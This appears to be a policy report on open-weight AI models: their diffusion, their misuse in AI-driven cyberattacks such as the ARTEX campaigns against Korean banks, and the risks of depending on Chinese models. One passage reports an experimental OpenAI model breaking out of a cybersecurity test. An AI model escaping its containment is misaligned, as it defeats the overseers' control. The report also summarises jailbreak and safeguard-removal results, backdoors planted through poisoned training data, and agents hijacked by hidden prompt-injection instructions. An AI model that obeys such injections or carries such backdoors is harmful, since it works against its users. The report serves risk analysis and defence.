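The result for gpt-oss-120b is impressive, but the model has weak competition in its size class. By late May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, and the runner-up, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million. It is also among the smallest models in the class, which makes it easier to run than rivals with more than 200 billion parameters. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also supports its popularity, reporting that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models. Lambert and Brand work at Interconnects and use the same data, so this is not independent confirmation.

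Kimi K2 Thinking looks better by this metric than it did in CAISI's assessment. It scored 1.77 after 30 days, so it was doing well for a very large model, even though few people had downloaded it.

Early scores can miss later growth. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, well below tenth place. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million and ranked fourth in its class. Companies may have started using it late, or an automated system may have begun downloading it repeatedly, but the download data don't show which.

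Scores from different quarters are also hard to compare, because Lambert and Brand update the reference models every three months. GLM-5 had 362,000 downloads after a week and scored 5.93. GLM-5.3, released on 4 September 2026, had about 410,000 but scored only 3.39 on the Interconnects site, because the tenth-placed model's download count had roughly doubled.

### Token shares on OpenRouter

Token counts are closer to actual use, because a model has to run to process tokens. Among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand.

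Including closed models makes the Chinese share much smaller. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models account for 80 percent of usage. If open models account for the other 20 percent and Chinese developers have 72.7 percent of that, the Chinese share of all tokens is about 15 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different periods and one includes only ten models a month.

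Token shares among open models also change quickly. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had as much as 75.6 percent of the tokens in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share was down to 31.1 percent by January 2026. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent the next month, although the model had few downloads on Hugging Face. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero in August, but the zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Llama was still the second most downloaded family in March 2026.

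Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because they consider its range of models and users too limited, and think its figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. Tokens are also an uneven unit, since a coding agent that rereads a large program at every step can use more of them than hundreds of people asking short questions. Lambert and Brand reply to doubts about their data by pointing out that downloads, derivatives and tokens all show the same shift towards China. This agreement is good evidence for the overall trend, but Xiaomi's case shows that the measures can diverge for a single model.

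### Use in lower-income countries

Free weights could matter most where people cannot afford closed models, but there is little evidence on how much people in lower-income countries use open-weight models. Rai reports that Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud service to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, but this does not show how many customers buy it or what they do with it.

Download data are one indirect sign of how far capability has spread. In the year to August 2025, publishers in India accounted for 3.4 percent of downloads of new models, compared with 1 percent for France and 0.4 percent for Germany. Some people in a lower-income country are therefore adapting or building models that others want. Hugging Face also finds that models are usually most popular in the region that produced them, partly because developers choose models that handle their own language well.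 This preference would favour projects such as SEA-LION, but it also means that users in China may account for much of Qwen's worldwide download total.

A lack of computing power is a likely obstacle to the spread of capability in poorer countries, since research that Longpre and colleagues cite finds computing power concentrated in wealthy ones. To measure that spread, a researcher would need data on downloads and hosted requests by the user's country, and some idea of which other models those users could afford.

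### The argument from release to diffusion

People who expect open weights to spread frontier capability quickly often rely on an argument like this:

1. Developers often release weights that are close to the frontier.
2. Anyone can get these weights.
3. Anyone who gets them can run them.
4. Anyone who runs them can adapt them.
5. Frontier capability therefore spreads at the pace of releases.

The best open models are close to the best closed models if "close" means several months behind. 凤凰网 reports that they reach closed models' scores on AI World's combined ranking two to five months later, a slightly shorter lag than most government and research estimates. Frequent releases are weaker evidence of spreading capability than they seem, because many of the released models are far from the frontier and don't narrow this gap. For example, Hugging Face's list of fifteen notable releases in four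 weeks includes a small speech model.

The second premise is nearly true. The main exceptions are large companies that need a separate licence for some of the strongest models, and people with slow internet connections. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 is about 1.4 terabytes, which takes 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second and 13 days at 10 megabits per second.

### Who can run a large model

The third premise is false for most people. Kimi K3 needs a data-centre server even after quantization. Versions exist for software that runs on personal computers, but even at one bit per weight, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

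Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users with powerful hardware pulled up the mean. Newly created models also grew faster in size than downloaded ones, and Longpre and colleagues think that adoption may trail development by more than a year. Their figures cover every type of model, including small search tools that developers have no reason to enlarge, so they probably exaggerate how far language-model users lag behind development.

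Skill is a smaller obstacle for individuals than it used to be. Three publishers that repackage models for easy use, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had more than 22 percent of downloads of new models. Someone with a desktop program and a converted file can run a small model without writing code. A company that wants to serve a trillion-parameter model to thousands of customers still needs engineers who can divide it across many chips and keep it running. The number of organisations with such engineers is unknown.

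Hosted access avoids both problems and can be cheap. The list price for GLM-5.2 is $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, so some projects that were too expensive before are now affordable.

Closed models, like open ones, are available through hosts, usually from the day they launch. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which customers could use six months earlier. For customers who could pay for GPT-5.2, GLM-5.2 brought a lower price and a choice of hosts, but no new capability. Open models do bring new capability to people who can't use closed ones because of the price, the country they live in, a safety filter, or a rule against sending confidential data to another company. A hosted open model helps people under such a rule only if they trust the host.

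### Who can adapt one

The fourth premise is not always necessary for the conclusion, because someone who wants help with programming or translation can use a model without adapting it. Adaptation matters when the original model lacks a language, a specialised skill or a behaviour that the user wants.

The hardware needed to adapt a model also depends on the model's size. An adapter for a small model needs little computing power, while full retraining of Kimi K3 needs hundreds of data-centre chips. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely, those made with adapters or similar low-compute methods had 8.8 percent of downloads in 2025. Many of these models generate images in a particular artistic style, so the figure is better evidence that individuals can adapt some models than that they can adapt frontier models.

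Hosted training services such as Tinker let customers rent the hardware, but do not supply good training examples or a reliable way to score the results. Cursor had both, and the money for a large training run. A small company would have gained much less from the same weights.

### Which users the conclusion fits

The conclusion applies to cloud providers, large technology companies, well-funded laboratories and governments with their own data centres. They can run a new model soon after its release and have the staff to adapt it. Those that cannot buy the best closed models, or do not want to depend on them, benefit most.

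Developers who use open-weight models through a hosting service get access to new models as they are released, but they have less control over a model than someone with a private copy. If they could already use closed models, they mostly gain a lower price.

People who run models on a laptop depend on progress in small models. Qwen3.8-27B takes about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so its release matters more to them than Kimi K3's. The usual lag estimates follow the best open model of any size, so they do not measure how soon a model as small as Qwen3.8-27B reaches a given frontier score.

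Governments can also affect how quickly a released model comes into use. Luong contrasts the leading American laboratories' focus on frontier models with China's emphasis on open development and rapid deployment across its economy. China's separate effort to get businesses to use the models suggests that releasing weights is not enough to spread a capability. For a small business in a poor country, with slow internet and no way to pay a foreign host, a new release may change nothing until someone nearby offers a service built on it.

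## Misuse of models that cannot be recalled

Some people who benefit from a new open-weight model want to break into computers or hurt others, and the developer cannot take the model back from them. Deleting the download page does not remove existing copies. Anyone who can change the weights can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot notice an attack or close the attacker's account. On this argument, each release permanently gives every user all of the model's capabilities.

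Removing the safeguards is cheap, costing a few thousand dollars in computing power according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

Large models are expensive to run, so not every user can run them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says that GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to work at a useful speed. Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had recorded no attacks that used Kimi K3 and think it costs too much for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Attackers who rent access instead depend on a host that can filter requests and keep records.

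The claim that released models cannot be recalled is harder to dispute. ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI models to search computer networks for weaknesses. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because attackers were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. People can copy model weights just as freely.

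A model can also become more dangerous after its release, when people write new programs for using it. One such program, ARTEX, gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. With a program like this, a model that could only advise a hacker when it came out may carry out much of the intrusion itself, and the developer cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. The danger also falls as software companies fix the flaws that an old model can exploit, and as newer models make the old one less useful to attackers.

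### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

The amount being subtracted is never zero, because attackers already have search engines, ordinary hacking software, earlier open-weight models and whatever help they can get from closed models.

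The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied this standard in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Models have since become much better at attacking software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 has since made a similar ability available in an open-weight model.

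One of Anthropic's internal tests gives a rough measure of what GLM-5.3 added. The model took full control of the target program in 4 percent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. Four successes is a small number, but none of the other open models tested could do those tasks.

The result of such a comparison depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. Each release may add very little compared with the previous open model, while a long series of releases adds a great deal. A useful estimate requires comparing the new model with what attackers can get and tracking the total change over several years.

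### What the models refuse

Testers can measure how readily an unaltered model helps with harmful requests. CAISI gave thirty clearly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models had in CAISI's 2025 tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, with jailbreaks, those models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models.

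CAISI then asked GLM-5.2 to build working exploits in ten longer tasks with no openly malicious wording, and the model never refused. A security tester and a criminal may need the same exploit, so a model that refuses only when someone states a bad purpose will help both.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak too. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that all failed against Claude. They also removed the safeguards from a copy of the model, which then refused only 6 percent of harmful requests and, according to Kumari, could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to publicise these results. But according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive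 tasks it was given.

When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the American models, it tested the closed models with their developers' separate filters switched on, because ordinary customers encounter those filters. GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own server. The results therefore describe what each user would face, but they don't show which developer trained its model better.

### Biology

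There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did.

CAISI scored whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would count as a safeguard failure. Another part of CAISI's assessment suggests that many of the answers could be correct. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0 percent for GPT-5.5.

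Even correct answers would not establish how much risk the model adds, because a person who wanted to make a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and could already read textbooks and published papers. A better experiment would give some volunteers the open model and others only their usual sources, then compare how well both groups carry out harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. CAISI's test was not designed to make this comparison. It supports the narrower conclusion that GLM-5.2 as released has fewer barriers to such questions than the leading American services.

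Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, predicted at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a level where they could do harm.

### The South Korean breaches

In late September 2026, someone began breaking into South Korean financial companies. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). Yegaram Savings Bank lost data on about 40,000 customers and Shinhan Bank on 25,727. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and got in through less protected ones, such as a service that loan brokers use to check on applications.

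The American security company CrowdStrike learned a good deal about the attacker's methods from working files left on servers that anyone could access, and published its analysis on 7 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Regulators were still investigating whether the same hackers carried out all the attacks.

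The models seem mostly to have made the attacks faster. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, thinks human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The attacks do not seem to have needed exceptional skill, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the models that scored zero on Anthropic's exploit test.

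Many of the targets also had poor security. Regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security failings at 130, including missing software updates and no overnight monitoring. KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68 hours to detect its breach, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, blocked the attempts against them, as The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports.

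A closed model could probably have done the same work. ARTEX can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best of these are better at hacking than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But the attacker would have had to get past the model's safeguards, and the company running it could have closed the account if it noticed the activity.

Published weights may also have mattered less than the headlines suggest. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a proxy or reseller rather than running a private copy. DeepSeek could have sold the same weakly protected service without publishing the weights. But open weights would have made the attacker harder to stop, because someone cut off by one host can move to another.

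### Attacks in 14 countries

On 17 October, a hacking group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began a larger campaign with ARTEX. It ran the program mainly on a DeepSeek model and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

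It is uncertain how many of the attacks worked. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The company gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that includes intrusions in which it has only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so the lower number is safer to rely on.

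The AI tools again had their clearest effect on speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the agents tried several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed. A person still directed the agents in Chinese.

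The planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, 560 times what AISI allowed for each attempt at its separate cyber tasks. The agents probably reread much of the material many times, so the real difference in effort is smaller.

Experts disagree about how skilled the attackers were without the model. CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda has attacked governments and energy companies since 2021, which suggests that the model mainly saved experienced hackers time. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group described the attackers as unsophisticated. If he is right, the model also gave them skills they lacked, and so made more difference to the campaign. He added that there is no evidence yet of hacking without a person in control.

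The results cannot be attributed to DeepSeek alone, because the group also used another commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A strong closed model could have done the same work, but its provider would have had a chance to notice an account sending more than a billion tokens of hacking instructions. If a group runs open weights on its own machines, no outside company sees that traffic.

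### Misuse of closed models

Hackers also use closed models. TeamT5 and another security company, CyCraft, found open and closed models in use among Chinese hacking groups:

| Attacker | AI used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Writing exploit code |
| Huapi | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system |
| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Collecting internet addresses and mapping a company's domains |
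| Slime22 | Claude Code | Moving through a Taiwanese technology company's network |
| A company that sells hacking software | ChatGPT | Helping to decrypt messages stolen from a Western think tank |

In the Korean case, the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. The attacker also ran other companies' models inside Claude Code, so the use of Claude Code alone does not prove that Anthropic's model was used for the hacking.

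TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that Chinese hackers want Western models but prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable, cheap and has safeguards that are much easier to get around. By his account, what an open model adds for attackers is often convenience. That can still matter a great deal, because an attacker who spends less time on each target can attack more of them. According to TeamT5 figures reported by NDTV, Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI, although other things may have changed over the same period.

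### Open models in defence

Safeguards can also block people who are trying to stop an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed American models refused to analyse its attacker's code. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the attacker was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test.

A request to explain malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from another attacker. This is why the American models refused, and also why GLM-5.2 agreed to build exploits for CAISI. A closed model's developer can solve this by verifying customers and relaxing the safeguards for trusted ones, but the victim of an attack may not have time to wait for verification.

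Access programmes of this kind can work well on a larger scale, letting defenders benefit from a powerful model while its weights stay closed. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, the company decides who counts as a defender. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence. Academics who can't get access can use open models instead.

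Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. His argument is strongest when a similar open model already exists. It is weaker when a model is clearly ahead, as Mythos Preview was in April, because keeping that model closed gave defenders several months in which attackers had nothing like it.

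Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from the same release, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a bank has to update every system it runs. Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model themselves, but many of the Korean firms had not even installed the latest security updates, so a free copy of GLM-5.3 would have done little for them.

### Leaving dangerous abilities out

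Developers cannot control an open-weight model after release, but they can change it beforehand. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI tools that can carry out serious attacks. Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

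Leaving material about attacks out of a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, so an attacker who removes the refusals can use it. If the model never learned the skill, the attacker has to teach it, which requires suitable data, computing power and expertise.

This protection has limits. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, and a developer cannot remove programming ability without ruining the model for its main customers. A user can also supply missing information in a prompt or train the model further. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says no existing method removes all the risk.

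Limiting a model's offensive skills could also hurt defenders, because they need to understand attacks. The new Chinese models reportedly combine weaker offensive skills with better defensive ones, and earlier results suggest that the two can be separated. For example, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but not at exploiting them. A developer might therefore train a model to find flaws without giving it practice in exploiting them.

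Ding and Anderson do not give test scores for Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. A convincing test would measure each model's hacking ability as released, then have specialists try to restore the lost ability and record how much time and money they needed. The changes also do not affect earlier models, so anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 or Tencent's Hy3 can keep using it.

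### Warning defenders first

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with its cyber abilities intact but tried to prepare defenders. It carried out security reviews and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights. It also delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing.

The defenders in Project Glasswing had a much longer head start, at most about five months. The lag between closed and open models limits how long this kind of protection lasts.

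A warning helps only if the software's maker writes a fix and users install it before attackers exploit the flaw. In another Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two browser flaws to combine them into a working exploit. This took eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A company that waits two weeks to install the fix for a public flaw could be exposed for nearly all of that time.

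Z.ai could only warn organisations about flaws it had already found, and users will keep finding new ones with the published model. Biology has no close equivalent of a software update that could protect everyone shortly before a model is released. If open models do become able to help make biological weapons, developers will have to rely more on leaving the ability out or keeping the weights closed.

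## Dependence on models made abroad

Companies that build products on a foreign model take on four risks. The model's developer may receive their data. The model may repeat a foreign government's political line. It may also be easy to hijack, write insecure code or have hidden faults. The developer may later stop publishing new versions or offer them on worse terms. Each risk depends on how the company accesses the model.

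| Risk | Developer's own service | Another company's servers | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the developer | Yes | Not unless the host shares it | Not in normal use |
| Political censorship | In the weights, perhaps with extra filters | In the weights | In the weights, which the user can retrain |
| Hijacking, insecure code, hidden faults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of updates or good terms | Developer can end access at any time | Customer can change hosts | Copy keeps working but grows old |

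### Data sent to the developer

DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave this as one reason for removing the company's products from civilian agencies. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS also objected to the personal information DeepSeek collects when people open an account. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, so the Chinese government could obtain prompts typed into DeepSeek's app.

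An article in War on the Rocks warns that pieces of users' code and business plans go straight into systems that China's security services can access. That can happen when someone uses a Chinese developer's app or API, but a company that runs Qwen's weights on its own servers sends Alibaba nothing. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that in April 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, said Chinese developers could hand over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere. Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks, so Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would not ordinarily have seen code from Anysphere's customers.

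A private copy of a model can still leak data through the software around it. The weights themselves cannot open a network connection, but that software can. If a company gives the model access to its files and the internet, an attacker who takes control of the model can make it send the files out.

### Political censorship

CAISI measures censorship by asking a model about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and calculating the share of the party's talking points that its answers match. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was level with that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

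CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that in English, too, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. This was true even when CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so self-hosting does not remove the censorship. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the scores in its two reports are not comparable.

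How much this matters depends on the product. A programming assistant will rarely have to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but such subjects will often come up in a news summary, a school tutor or a travel service that covers Taiwan and Tibet.

### Hijacking and insecure code

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may mistake these instructions for its user's request and follow them. According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights was not the cause of the difference.

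The test results do not support the Manhattan Institute's suggestion that China may have made the models easy to jailbreak on purpose. A developer that spent less effort on security training would get the same scores, and GLM-5.2 later refused far more malicious requests than DeepSeek's models had.

Some models also write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain subjects or users. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or another politically sensitive subject, even if it was irrelevant to the task. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 20 flawed programs in 100 would rise to at most 30. In June 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the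 US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent.

These results are worrying for a government contractor whatever their cause, but they do not prove sabotage. Training a model to avoid a political subject may also disrupt its work on unrelated tasks that mention it. Testing American models with the same prompts, and naming other governments as the employer, would help distinguish a general weakness from a bias against American users.

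A deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, would be harder to find. Anthropic and AISI showed that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant one. Testers who don't know the trigger have to guess it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible triggers three tokens long, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. The Manhattan Institute, which supports restricting reliance on Chinese models, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any of them.

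### What fine-tuning changes

The results from CAISI, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen are for models as their developers released them. They don't show how much of the behaviour remains after an adopter trains the model further, and that amount probably differs between the risks.

Fine-tuning mostly changes the behavior that its examples or rewards cover. Cursor trained Composer 2 on programming, which probably did little to change the model's answers about Chinese politics. A company that wants different answers can train for them directly. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and an adopter could probably remove political refusals in a similar way. Replacing a false account with a true one takes more work, because someone has to write accurate examples.

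Adopters can also make a model more resistant to hijacking by training it on attacks. A backdoor is the flaw most likely to remain after further training, because the adopter does not know what to train against.

The House Homeland Security Committee's claim that derivatives keep the original model's behaviour is therefore a sensible starting assumption, but too strong as a general rule. Testers could check it by giving Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 the same political questions and coding tasks and comparing the answers.

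### Losing updates or favourable terms

A company that has downloaded a model can keep it, but within a year the model will be well behind newer ones. The company then depends on the developer being willing and able to release a successor. In a brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the developers' business models will last. Some licences already have stricter terms for large companies.

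American policy can also interrupt the supply. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, after Washington tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An American company that built on Zhipu's GLM models could wait longer for the next version because of its own government's export controls.

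In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a Chinese turn to closed models ever since R1, but open releases had continued. The prediction looks more plausible now that Alibaba has released its latest flagship model without the weights, although other Chinese developers were still releasing theirs as of November.

Accusations of copying add to the uncertainty. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies'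 development strategy.

The advisory is about harm to the American laboratories whose models were copied, so it is weak evidence that a company is in danger when it runs Qwen on its own servers. It does give that company a reason to expect further American measures against the developers it relies on.

### The House inquiry

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models. The letter to Airbnb said that such companies were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", as quoted in IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*.

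The chairmen's tone had changed by late July, when they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. In that letter, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published, they accepted that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models, including lower costs and less reliance on a few American suppliers. They called for tailored safeguards in sensitive applications and for better American alternatives.

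The committees published their joint report on 20 November, after studying documents and internal evaluations from the three companies and receiving classified briefings. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash approved and deployed several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere built Composer on Kimi K2.5.

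The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. They found that companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. The committees did not estimate the cost of running a model in-house, so companies like Airbnb may save less than this comparison suggests. They also found that the Chinese models may behave in ways ordinary tests do not detect.

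Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also had a commercial reason, since its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models.

### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen say the same thing happened with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces and power companies used widely before the government restricted new drone models in December 2025.

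The comparison is convincing about how adoption happens. A cheap product solves a real problem, each buyer makes a reasonable choice, and nobody is responsible for the dependence that results from all these choices together. The comparison is weaker on what happens after adoption.

A downloaded model runs without any further help from its developer, so it keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or Beijing bans exports. The developer also cannot switch it off or change it. A telecom carrier, by contrast, normally depends on its supplier for spare parts and software updates, and those updates can be used to get into the network.

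Replacing a model is also easier than replacing Huawei's equipment on thousands of towers. If a program sends its requests in a standard format, an engineer can switch it to another model in an afternoon, though the company must still test the new model and rewrite some prompts. Replacing a fine-tuned model takes longer because the company must repeat the training. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, compared with years for Huawei's equipment.

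Anyone can examine the weights, but they cannot be read like a program. Researchers can run any test as often as they like and still miss a rare behaviour. Even so, they can do more with an open-weight model than with a closed American one, which customers can test only from outside and which its developer can change without warning.

Models are harder to trace than routers, which stay in one place and carry their maker's name. A model can pass through three companies and be renamed, so an agency could order the removal of every Chinese model and be unable to tell whether any remained.

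Adopters depend on foreign developers mainly for future versions. Cursor moved from Kimi K2.5 towards its own model once it had access to SpaceX's computing power. Most adopters don't have that option, so next year they will again choose among whatever open models are available.

### Lawfare's reply and DoorDash's precautions

Uren (2026), writing for the national security site Lawfare, finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies. He writes that any AI system might have faults that security tests miss, so if that is the danger, companies should prepare for it wherever a model comes from.

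He is right that a warning about undetectable problems gives a company little to act on. But the hijacking and coding results are specific, and they differ between models. The developers' situations also differ, since a Chinese developer may be unable to refuse a request from its country's intelligence services. A buyer can reasonably consider both without assuming that a model contains a backdoor.

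Uren thinks DoorDash already behaves as a careful company should. It treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including the actions a model proposes, so ordinary software can check a proposed refund, for example, before any money moves. It also compares each model file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents, with the expected one. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but not that the original was safe. DoorDash accepts only secure file formats, because loading some other formats can run a program hidden in the file. It uses several overlapping guardrails, so that one failure does not let an attack through.

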